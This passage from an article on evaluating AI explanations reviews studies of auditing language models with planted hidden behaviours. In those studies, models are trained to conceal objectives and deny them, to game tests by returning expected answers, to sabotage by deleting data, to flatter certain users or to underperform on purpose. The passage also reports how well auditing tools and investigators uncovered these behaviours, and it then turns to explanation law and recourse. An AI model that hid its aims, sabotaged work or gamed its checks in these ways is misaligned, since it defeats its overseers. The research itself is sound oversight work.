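Only the concept scores led people to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. To use this method, a developer collects examples of a concept, such as X-rays with hospital tags, and calculates how strongly the concept affects the model's score for a class. She therefore has to think of the tag before she can test for it. When the researchers tested only legitimate medical concepts, the scores did not reveal the fault.

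*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some methods may be able to reveal unsuspected cues. It proposes a way to score how well different kinds of explanation do this. But even if explanations of faulty and sound models differ measurably, a developer with no other model for comparison may not notice the difference.

### Language models with planted behaviours

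A fault in a language model can be harder to define in advance than a tag on an X-ray, because the model might do almost anything. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Such a search can therefore succeed, but with only four teams, the success rate for similar teams could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. People who have learned the objective can't repeat the exercise.

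One solution is to use AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that one such investigator found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this approach to compare tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, each to have one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

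Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the models using either sample conversations or invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. Before this second step, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts. The stronger method reduced this to about 2%.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model in each condition and ended each attempt with ten guesses.

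| Extra tool | What the tool does | Attempts that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Batch text completion | A helper writes many text fragments, and the model continues them outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Batch user sampling | A helper sets up many conversations, and the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | A helper writes many questions and the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
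| The same techniques without the helper | The investigator writes each prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Automated audit summaries | Another AI system probes the model and summarises the results | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Most of these are ways of questioning a model, not explanation methods. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or named features came closest to explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or alter internal activity, including honesty steering. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger concealment. Asking a wider variety of questions worked better overall than looking inside the model.

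The averages also depend on only 14 behaviours, however many attempts the investigator made. If a tool's effect varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average effect has a margin of error of about 14 points. The gains from the best tools are larger than this margin, but the five-point loss from the audit summaries could easily disappear with different behaviours.

### Good tools that did not help the investigator

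Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, a language model was told what the planted behaviour was and judged whether a tool's output pointed towards it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the investigator, and the researchers give three reasons for this.

The investigator often neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the investigator did not use it at all. Tools could also distract it. When given the audit summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering often produced admissions of faults the models did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

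The third reason is that it is easier to recognise evidence of a known fault than to work out from the evidence what the fault is. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A tool that lists features of the model's internal activity found some related to the format of programming problems. A judge who knows about the cheating can see the connection, but the investigator asked ordinary questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, a heat map is much more useful to someone who already suspects the hospital tag.

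Internal tools sometimes helped. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the same feature-listing tool raised the number of successful attempts from 1 to 8 out of 16. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had used that model while adjusting their tools. Batch prefilling, which needs no access to the model's internal activity, succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

The gap may shrink as investigators improve. Anthropic has also described introspection adapters (April 2026), a newer technique that trains a language model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. If the reports are accurate, the investigator has less to work out. But honesty steering shows why researchers should also test such a tool on models with nothing to report.

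*AuditBench* does not measure false alarms. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, and its scoring does not penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A real auditor who reported ten possible faults in every model would waste a lot of developers' time.

### An audit that included sound models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and included two sound versions without this training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to classify the five models, the same job they do in Anthropic's real audits.

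He classified all five models correctly, which guessing by coin toss would achieve one time in 32. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur but gave the sound models some chance of being saboteurs, partly because they behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released models.

The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of notes. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Testing the auditor one conversation at a time would have made it look far more reliable than its final reports were.

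Every investigator in the experiment used the automated auditor, so it can't show how much the tool contributed. Treutlein and colleagues also stress that the saboteurs made no effort to hide. Other planted-fault experiments have been less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators who could only question the models could not identify those that deliberately underperformed.

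### Correcting a tumour classifier

A developer has to fix a model's faults as well as find them. Stumpf and colleagues describe an experiment that covers both tasks, which participants designed at the Dagstuhl seminar. In their design, a model sorts medical images into five types of tumour, numbered from least to most dangerous, and has particular trouble telling type 2 from type 3.

1. Developers train a possibly flawed model and set aside some images for a final test.
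2. The researchers choose 20 other images, of which the model gets three wrong.
3. Medical experts review the model's answers and correct any they think are wrong. Some experts see explanations and others do not.
4. Developers retrain the model with each group's corrections.
5. They compare the retrained models on the images they set aside.

The seminar participants chose three errors because more might destroy the experts' trust in the model. For the same reason, the experts would be told that the model is well trained but can make mistakes. The participants did not decide whether to give the model's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. Giving 95% would be a mistake because it implies one error in 20 images, and an expert who had found one error might stop looking for more.

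Testing every expert on the same three errors can show whether explanations help experts catch those three, but it provides almost no evidence about the model's errors in general. Suppose experts catch half of the errors without explanations and 70% with them. With about 31 experts in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if every judgement counts as independent. But explanations may help much more with some errors than with others. If their benefit varies between errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an estimate of the average benefit based on three errors has a margin of error of about 50 points either way, however many experts take part.

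A simple remedy is to show different experts different errors. Each expert would still see three errors among 20 images, so the model would look no worse to anyone, but with 30 experts in each group the experiment could cover 90 errors.

The retraining step has a similar weakness, because three corrected labels will hardly affect a model that has learned from thousands of images. On a final test of 1,000 images, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about two points, which would probably hide any improvement. Experts can also correct a label by looking at the tumour, without using the explanation.

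Explanations are more likely to help if experts can correct the model's reasons. For example, if a heat map showed that the model relies on a ruler at the edge of the picture, an expert could tell the developers to mask rulers in every training image. That one correction could affect hundreds of cases. The design could easily allow such corrections, since the seminar's list of possible repairs includes masking irrelevant parts of the input and changing a rule or the weight of a feature.

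### Measuring success in an audit

The seminar prioritized criteria such as understanding, faithfulness and coverage for auditing. It considered reliance and how well the person and model perform together irrelevant, presumably because an auditor may never use the model to make a decision.

Explanations used to find faults need to cover many cases, because a fault may affect only a few. If a lending model treats 1% of applicants unfairly, an auditor who reads explanations for 20 random decisions has only an 18% chance of seeing one of them. She would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance. The seminar's participants therefore preferred explanations of the whole model for audits, but noted that an odd explanation of a single decision can be a good reason to investigate further.

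An evaluation of auditing should exclude performance at the model's own task, because an auditor who makes excellent lending decisions with a discriminatory model has not audited it. Researchers can instead measure how well auditors do their own task by counting the faults they find, the faults they miss and their false alarms. The experiments with language models show that understanding and faithfulness are poor substitutes for this measure, because an investigator can ignore or misinterpret accurate evidence from a tool.

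Some standards are difficult to check. Stumpf and colleagues point out that lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid their loans, so part of the evidence about fairness is missing. Other properties depend on facts outside the model. Its security, for instance, may depend on where its training data came from, which an ordinary explanation of its outputs won't reveal.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

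The main objection to all these experiments is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in kind. Adebayo and colleagues made their false cues reliable signs of a class, whereas a natural cue may be only loosely associated with a class and mixed with real symptoms. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a narrow behaviour into a finished language model changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity. A fault that develops gradually during the main training might leave no such trace.

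The researchers' own results support the objection. The investigator's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, although the 14 behaviours were the same. How the researchers planted a behaviour therefore made a bigger difference (29.1 points) than the best tool did (22.5 points).

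The ranking of the tools also changed, so comparing them with each other has the same problem. Batch text completion did best overall, but most of its gains came on models that had learned from documents. On the hardest models, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones, because a model has usually not been trained to deny a fault it acquired by accident. A developer looking for an accidental bias may therefore have an easier job than the investigators in *AuditBench*.

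The reply to this objection is that there is no complete list of a model's natural faults to check reports against. If investigators report four problems in an ordinary model, nobody knows how many they missed, and it may be impossible to tell whether a fifth report is a false alarm or a discovery. *AuditBench* has this problem on a small scale because Llama had quirks before anyone trained it further, and an investigator who reports one of those gets no credit.

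This is a good reason to use planted faults, but it doesn't justify treating the success rates as estimates of how many natural faults an audit would catch. A failure is usually more informative than a success. If a tool doesn't help people find a simple planted cue, developers have little reason to rely on it for subtler ones. A tool that succeeds needs further tests on faults planted in several ways.

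Researchers could also reuse natural faults that others have found. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Badgeley and colleagues showing that a model for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the image. Investigators who had not heard of this could examine such a model, one group with an explanation tool and one without. Researchers could then count how many in each group found the scanner problem, though they would still have to check any other faults separately.

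## Explaining credit and hiring decisions to the people affected

Studies of fraud analysts and doctors could measure whether explanations improved their decisions. That measure does not apply to people seeking a loan or a job, who neither choose the system that assesses them nor use it to make decisions. An applicant may want to know why the lender refused her, to contest a refusal based on a mistake, or to learn what she could change to get a different answer, which researchers call recourse. An explanation can serve one of these aims without serving the others.

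### What the law requires

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. To explain the assessment, the agency gave her a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, that score showed very good credit, so it could hardly have been the basis for the refusal.

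The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. In a later Austrian case, the Court ruled that the main purpose of the information is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither sending a complex formula nor describing every step meets this standard. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

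An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the customer to receive much more, including the formula, her value on every factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. A short explanation is easier to understand but gives her little to check it against. The ruling partly addresses this by requiring a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data to give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The regulator could therefore test the explanation's faithfulness, and a study with lay people could test whether the shorter version is useful to them.

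American law is older and more specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, either in its notice or on request. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply give "length of residence" as a reason.

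Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a person takes part. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that they harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The list includes systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness but excludes those for detecting financial fraud, so a cardholder whose payment was declined as suspected fraud would probably have to rely on the GDPR.

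It is not entirely clear whether Article 86 applies yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An amending regulation, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and most duties attached to such systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. It did not postpone Article 86 by name, so on paper the article already applies. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply yet.

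The amended transitional rule also points to the later date. If a system was on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, the Act binds the companies that use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant is therefore unlikely to be able to enforce Article 86 against a lender before December 2027, although the GDPR right already applies. A lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might never owe her an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the system's design changes.

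BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that an Article 86 explanation should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and complain to a regulator. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. This would make the right much more useful, but it is a lot to expect from a provision that mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Even an accurate explanation of one refusal will rarely reveal that the training data were biased.

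Each of the three rules can become a test.

| Rule | What the explanation must provide | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied | Does the account match the model? Can the person write an objection that bears on the decision? |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Can the person say what the system contributed and what a human decided? |
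| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | Do the reasons match the model? Can the person state them? |

None of these rules requires a lender to tell applicants how to get approved, so a lender can comply without offering any recourse.

### One refused loan

Suppose a European lender uses a model to score applicants and approves anyone who scores at least 490. Everyone starts with 560 points. The model adds 4 points for every €100 of monthly income and 1 for every month in the current job. It subtracts 1 point for every €100 of debt, 30 for every missed payment on record, and 5 for every year of age over 50. One applicant scores 480, so the lender refuses her. Her record shows two missed payments, but one of them belongs to another customer.

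The last two columns show how many points she is ahead of or behind the average for two groups of applicants.

| Input | Her record | Points | Against all applicants | Against applicants who barely passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | −60 | −50 | +10 |
| Debt | €9,000 | −90 | −40 | +8 |
| Age | 58 | −40 | −32 | −34 |
| Time in job | 14 months | +14 | −30 | +4 |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | +96 | −24 | −4 |

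For a simple model like this one, SHAP with the average applicant as its baseline would produce the fourth column. A lender listing reasons could take the top four: missed payments, debt, age and time in job. The commentary on Regulation B also allows lenders to compare her with applicants at or just above the pass mark. That method would give only age and income, because people who barely passed had slightly more missed payments than she did. Both lists accurately describe the model, but only the first gives her a chance of discovering the mistake.

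Even the first list may not be enough. She did miss one payment, so "missed payments" looks correct to her unless she sees that two are recorded. She would see this in an attribution that displays the recorded values, but not in a bare list of reasons. In Europe she can get the figure through a separate right to see her data, which the Court of Justice of the European Union distinguishes from the right to an explanation. Americans refused because of a credit report can get a copy and dispute it. An experiment on contesting decisions should therefore give people the explanation together with the records they could obtain, or it will underestimate their ability to contest.

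The third kind of explanation is a suggested change. Programs that generate these are usually designed to find small changes. They often measure the size of a change by dividing it by the standard deviation of that input, so that years and euros are comparable. Suppose the standard deviations are 12 years for age, €5,000 for debt, 40 months for time in a job, €800 for income and 1 for the number of missed payments.

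| Change | Size | New score | Could she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be two years younger | 0.17 | 490 | No |
| Repay €1,000 of debt | 0.20 | 490 | If she has the money |
| Stay in the job ten more months | 0.25 | 490, or 485 if she turns 59 meanwhile | Yes, but it may not work |
| Earn €250 more a month | 0.31 | 490 | Perhaps |
| Remove the wrong missed payment | 1.00 | 510 | Yes, by contesting it |

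When the suggested changes to the loan applicant's record are ranked from smallest to largest, the first is impossible because it would require her to be younger, and the last is the one that corrects the lender's mistake. A designer can easily forbid changes to age. The suggestion to wait until she has more experience is harder to handle, because it fails when she gets older in the meantime. Researchers can catch such failures by running the model again on the whole record as it would stand on the later date, instead of changing only one input.

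The suggestion to repay €1,000 would pass that check, and a study that counted only successful applications would rate it highly. But the applicant would have used her savings to make up for somebody else's missed payment. The missed payment would stay on her record and might lead a lender to refuse her next loan. A study of recourse should also record what each step costs the person and whether a cheaper one was available.

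Of the three formats, the attribution is the best for spotting the error if it shows her data, though people may find its five positive and negative numbers hard to read. The list of reasons is the easiest to repeat back. Only the suggested change shows what would be enough for her to pass, but it gives the least information about why she failed.

### Testing recourse and contesting

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) compared ways of explaining an unfavourable decision. Participants had to choose how to reapply, and in some scenarios they had circumstances that the algorithm had no data on. They were about as successful on reapplying with one suggested change as with a short list of reasons, but when the unknown circumstances mattered a lot, they did better overall with the reasons. Replacing the list with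 a feature attribution brought no improvement. Offering several suggested changes raised the success rate, but participants still did worse than with reasons when their private circumstances were important.

The likely explanation is that a reason lets applicants, who know their own situations, choose the remedy. The applications were hypothetical, so the experiments can't show whether people would carry out a plan that takes months. But they are evidence against the common assumption that suggesting a change is the natural way to offer recourse.

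In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave 199 people different explanations of a university admissions algorithm. They tested how well people understood it and also asked them whether they did, using the questionnaire that Stumpf and colleagues cite. People understood the algorithm better when they could see its inner workings, and also when they could change an applicant's details and watch the effect, though the interactive version took longer. Neither the format of the explanation nor how well people understood the algorithm affected their trust in its decisions.

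This gives some support to the idea that lenders should show how different data would change the result. But the participants could try many changes, including ones that mattered to them, while a refusal letter might describe only one. Someone who knows how an algorithm works in general may also still be unable to find a mistake in her own file.

A study of how well explanations help people contest decisions could plant such mistakes in applicants' files. Each participant would play an applicant, study a short life history and receive a refusal. Half of the files would contain an error that had changed the decision, such as the extra missed payment. Participants would see one of five letters: a refusal alone, a placebo, an attribution, a list of reasons or a suggested change. "Your score was too low" would be a good placebo because Regulation B does not accept it as a reason. Participants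 would then state the main reason for the refusal, say whether anything in the file was wrong, and choose what to do next. The researchers would run the model on the corrected or altered file to see whether each participant's chosen step succeeded.

As in the searches for planted faults, researchers need the files without errors so that they can count false alarms. False alarms matter to lenders because they have to answer every objection.

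Real applicants usually see one explanation and have no earlier ones to compare it with, whereas a fraud analyst can learn over hundreds of payments which lines of an explanation to ignore. Giving each participant ten refusals would teach them what a normal letter looks like, which an applicant doesn't know. Each participant should therefore see only one file, so the study needs many people. If 30% find the error with one letter and 50% with another, the study needs about 93 people per letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five letters, and as many files without errors as with them, that comes to about 930 participants. Each would take only a few minutes, and they could be ordinary members of the public, as applicants are.

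The weakest part is the role-play. Participants may remember an invented payment history better than their own, because they have just studied it. They are also not angry, ashamed or in urgent need of the money. A lender could run a more realistic version by randomly varying the wording of its actual letters, within the law, and counting corrections, appeals and successful reapplications.

### What people say they would do

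Before running such an experiment, researchers need to know which actions to look for. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. Looking at realistic but non-working screens, the doctors talked through how they would choose a drug dose with help from an AI recommendation, and the teachers talked through how they would place students in courses. From 737 quotations, the researchers compiled 12 categories of information and 60 actions that people would take using that information.

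The actions fall into three groups. Some take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record or messaging a colleague, and others outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to a parent. The third group is changes of mind. When asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more", and added that this was "not an active verb".

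Counting greater trust as an action makes the standard too easy to meet, because an empty explanation can increase trust. The first two groups of actions are more useful because researchers can observe them. Mansi and colleagues suggest that designers write down which action each piece of information should lead to, then check whether users take it. For a refusal letter, a designer might predict that showing the number of missed payments will lead people whose record is wrong to dispute it, which an experiment could refute.

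The list may not apply to applicants. The doctors and teachers used the system, and their decisions would affect patients and students. A doctor can override a dose or call a colleague, while a refused applicant may have only a letter and a phone number. Interviews with refused applicants would probably produce a shorter list with different entries, such as asking for a copy of the data, finding a free adviser or giving up.

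One finding that probably does carry over is that participants saw the explanation and features such as a "contact us" button as parts of the same system. An applicant who understands why the lender refused her is no better off if she can't find anyone to tell about a mistake. An experiment on contesting decisions should therefore either keep the route for objections the same in every letter or vary it deliberately.

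### Applicants, managers and watchdogs

Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar designed, but did not run, an experiment to test whether explanations help several audiences judge if a hiring system is fair. Stumpf and colleagues describe the system as software that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview.

| Who | What they want | Explanation the seminar suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | To get the job, and to check that the screening is fair | A suggested change |
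| Hiring manager | Promising candidates | The importance of each input |
| Watchdog, such as a union or ethics department | To find out whether the system treats groups unfairly | The importance of each input, including protected characteristics |
| Job centre staff | To help people apply | Possibly a suggested change |

(The seminar also considered descriptions of an "ideal" applicant, and thought that showing the system's confidence would be useful to everyone. The goals of the manager and the job centre staff follow from their jobs.)

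Advice that helps applicants get a better result can make the decisions less accurate. Suppose hiring software favours CVs that mention project management. Telling applicants to add the phrase would give them effective recourse, since adding it takes a minute and changes the result, but the manager would end up interviewing people who are good at editing their CVs. In lending, repaying a debt can make someone a safer borrower as well as raise her score, so the lender risks less by telling applicants that it counts. Researchers should therefore check whether a suggested change improves the outcome the decision is meant to predict, and report this separately from whether the change helps the applicant.

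A watchdog has to look across many cases, because unfair treatment may be invisible in a single one. If the software penalises gaps in employment, each rejected applicant with a gap can receive an accurate explanation that mentions it. Only someone who compares these applicants will notice that most of them are mothers. Stumpf and colleagues observe that victims of discrimination often don't realise that the system has disadvantaged them. Specialists who audit the model are better placed to find discrimination, so it would be wrong to judge a letter to one applicant by whether it reveals any.

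In the proposed experiment, each participant would see one of six screen designs and fill in a questionnaire about how well the system does its job, given their role. The questionnaire would measure perceived fairness, satisfaction and trust, and test actual understanding. Faithfulness, stability and coverage would be computed. Online workers could play the applicants, but the seminar participants thought managers would be harder to imitate and were unsure how to recruit enough real ones.

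The main weakness of this design is that it has no correct answer against which to check perceived fairness. An explanation that raises the ratings could be revealing a fair system or making an unfair one look better. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish informational fairness, which is whether people receive adequate information about a process, from procedural fairness, which is whether the process itself is fair. A considerate, well-written letter can improve informational fairness without changing procedural fairness. The Austrian credit agency's statement that it had given the data equal weight sounds even-handed but did not explain the refusal.

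Researchers could fix this by building two versions of the screening software, one of which marks down applicants for a protected characteristic such as age. They would show each participant one version, with or without explanations, and compare how fair participants rate it. A useful explanation should lower the biased version's rating and raise the other's or leave it unchanged. If it raises both, it is making people more comfortable with a system they ought to challenge. Participants would need to see enough cases to notice the bias, so the study would work better if they took the role of a watchdog rather than an applicant.

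Researchers cannot tell from any version of the experiment whether a particular rejection was a mistake, because nobody learns how a rejected candidate would have performed. Lenders have the same problem with the people they refuse. If a better letter doubles the number of successful appeals, the lender may have corrected many errors or made many bad loans. Planting errors in the data partly solves this, because researchers know what the model would have decided with accurate data, but they still don't know whether that decision would have been a good one. A lender could find out by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording how many repay, but it would have to accept the losses from those who don't.

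## Simulated users as a cheaper first test

Testing five refusal letters would take about 930 people, and the fraud experiments needed every available analyst to compare three explanation methods. Researchers with a dozen methods to choose from can't test them all with people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes first training an algorithm to do the participant's task, then recruiting people to test only the explanations that help the algorithm.

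### Training a stand-in for the participant

The method works as follows.

1. Researchers turn the use case into a question with a known answer, such as whether a payment was fraudulent.
2. They assemble what a participant would see for each case, such as the payment details, the model's score and an explanation, and convert it into numbers.
3. They train an algorithm to answer the question from those numbers, using cases with the answers attached. This corresponds to the practice round in a user study.
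4. They test the algorithm on new cases. They repeat the training and testing for each explanation method, and once with no explanation, then compare the accuracies.

In an example with invented numbers, a merchant's model has declined 200 payments, and the merchant has since learned that 130 were fraudulent and 70 were legitimate. The merchant wants explanations that help analysts spot the legitimate ones. For simplicity, the algorithm sees only that the model declined the payment and, if there is an explanation, the main reason. It has learned from earlier payments whether fraudulent or legitimate payments are more common for each reason.

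| What the algorithm sees | Fraudulent | Honest | Its answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 130 | 70 | Fraud | 130 |
| Method A: many attempts | 110 | 20 | Fraud | 110 |
| Method A: new device | 20 | 50 | Honest | 50 |
| Method B: many attempts | 98 | 52 | Fraud | 98 |
| Method B: new device | 32 | 18 | Fraud | 32 |

The algorithm is correct on 65% of the payments without an explanation, 80% with method A and 65% with method B. The merchant would test method A with analysts and drop method B.

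### How the algorithm compared with people

Chen and colleagues tried this on three questions. The first was what a model would predict about a person's income, and they took the human results for it from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal.

The second was about changed inputs. Participants saw the height and length of a piece of furniture and the price a model had predicted, then said whether a longer piece would have a higher predicted price. SHAP shows how much the current length adds to the predicted price. That amount can be large even if any extra length would lower the price, so it does not directly answer the question. LIME's weights show roughly how the predicted price changes near the current values.

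The third question was whether a model's training data contained an error, the surplus of 38-year-olds that Kaur and colleagues had planted. Participants saw scatter plots of the explanations for 1,000 people.

For the second and third questions, the researchers recruited 20 online workers for each version. The workers practised on 15 cases and answered 15 more.

| Question | Information | Algorithm correct | People correct |
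|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Changed inputs | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | Generalised additive model | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Data errors | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | Generalised additive model | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

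The explanations that clearly helped the algorithm also helped people most. A random ranking would have correctly separated the better explanations from the worse ones on all three questions only one time in 72. This is encouraging, but the researchers already expected LIME to beat SHAP on the furniture question, so that result was a weak test of the simulation.

The algorithm's accuracy predicts human accuracy poorly. The algorithm was perfect at detecting data errors with SHAP, while people were right two-thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues recommend paying attention only to large, statistically significant differences between explanations.

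LIME's lead in predicting the model can also be explained by the version used in the original user study, which included LIME's own estimate of the model's output. That estimate nearly reveals the answer. When the researchers showed the algorithm only LIME's weights, its accuracy after 100 training examples was 92%, below the 95% it reached with Anchors. Participants had also seen the estimate, so it may explain their improvement too.

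The simulation was also useful for designing the user study. With a SHAP explanation of one person's prediction, the algorithm detected the data error 63% of the time, but with explanations of 100 people's predictions it was almost always right. An experimenter who showed participants one explanation at a time might have wrongly concluded that SHAP was no use for detecting the error.

### What success and failure can show

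When the algorithm does better with an explanation, the explanation contains usable information, but people may not notice it, understand it or use it. In the invented example, method A helps because the declines it attributes to a new device are usually mistakes. An analyst who reads "new device" may instead see another reason to suspect fraud, and so do worse than with no explanation.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem in their pilot studies. Participants struggled with the furniture question when each item had three or more measurements. Several also took the instructions to mean that if length had a positive score, a longer item would cost more. They cut the measurements to two per item and shortened the instructions. Testing with an algorithm that receives only numbers would not have revealed either difficulty.

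An explanation that fails with simulated users may still help people. If a trained algorithm finds no usable information in an explanation, it is reasonable to start by assuming that people won't either, and so to rely more on failures than on successes. But this assumption can be wrong for at least three reasons.

The algorithm may need more examples than people do. When the researchers replaced their neural network with LightGBM, a common method based on decision trees, it answered the furniture question correctly only 48% of the time after 16 training examples, even with LIME, and almost every time after 64. People who had practised on 15 examples scored 69%. A researcher who had chosen LightGBM and trained it on about as many examples as the participants saw would have discarded LIME, the only explanation that worked.

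The algorithm may also be too good. A program calculates a fraud explanation from the payment details and a fixed model, so a sufficiently well-trained algorithm could work out everything in the explanation from the details alone. It would gain nothing from even the best explanation. An analyst with more than a hundred inputs to consider might gain a lot from being told which six matter. (The furniture experiment avoided this problem by using a different model for each item, so that the explanations contained information the measurements did not.)

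Finally, people know things that are not in the data. Suppose method B names the new device, and the analyst knows it is a phone that went on sale last week. She can guess that many honest customers have just bought one, but an algorithm trained on last year's payments can't.

### Simulating the fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the second fraud experiment. For each version of the screen, they trained an algorithm on 1,000 payments and tested it on 500. The next table shows dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

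| Version | Fraud model alone | Simulation | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Like the experiment with analysts, the simulation found no significant benefit from any explanation. Martin and colleagues treat this match as initial evidence for using simulations before user studies. The evidence is weak because both tests were too small to detect a modest benefit, and would probably have given the same result even if there was one.

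They also note that LIME did worst of the explanations with both the algorithm and the analysts. But each version used different payments, and the fraud model alone also did worst on the payments used for LIME. The simulation with LIME reduced regret by 37% compared with the fraud model alone, more than any other version did. The algorithm and the analysts may agree about LIME only because its payments were harder.

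The simulation was no better than the original fraud score at predicting which individual payments the analysts would call fraudulent. It therefore can't replace the analysts' judgement, but this isn't a failure, because its purpose is to measure information.

### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions as a person and already has much general knowledge, so it might overcome some of these limits. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models the tasks from a user study of two kinds of explanation. The best model reproduced six of the study's nine statistical findings. The models matched people best when predicting an AI's output and worst when reporting their confidence.

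Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran a much larger test in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, with 14 language models and adapted versions of five user studies. For the first four studies in the table, they compared how the models ranked the conditions with how people ranked them. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Study | Task | Conditions | Average correlation |
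|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learn from explanations, then predict new cases | 3 | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Classify people's incomes with an AI's advice | 3 | 0.67 |
| Model improvement | Change the training data to make a model more accurate | 3 | 0.57 |
| Engagement | Rate how likely they are to watch a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
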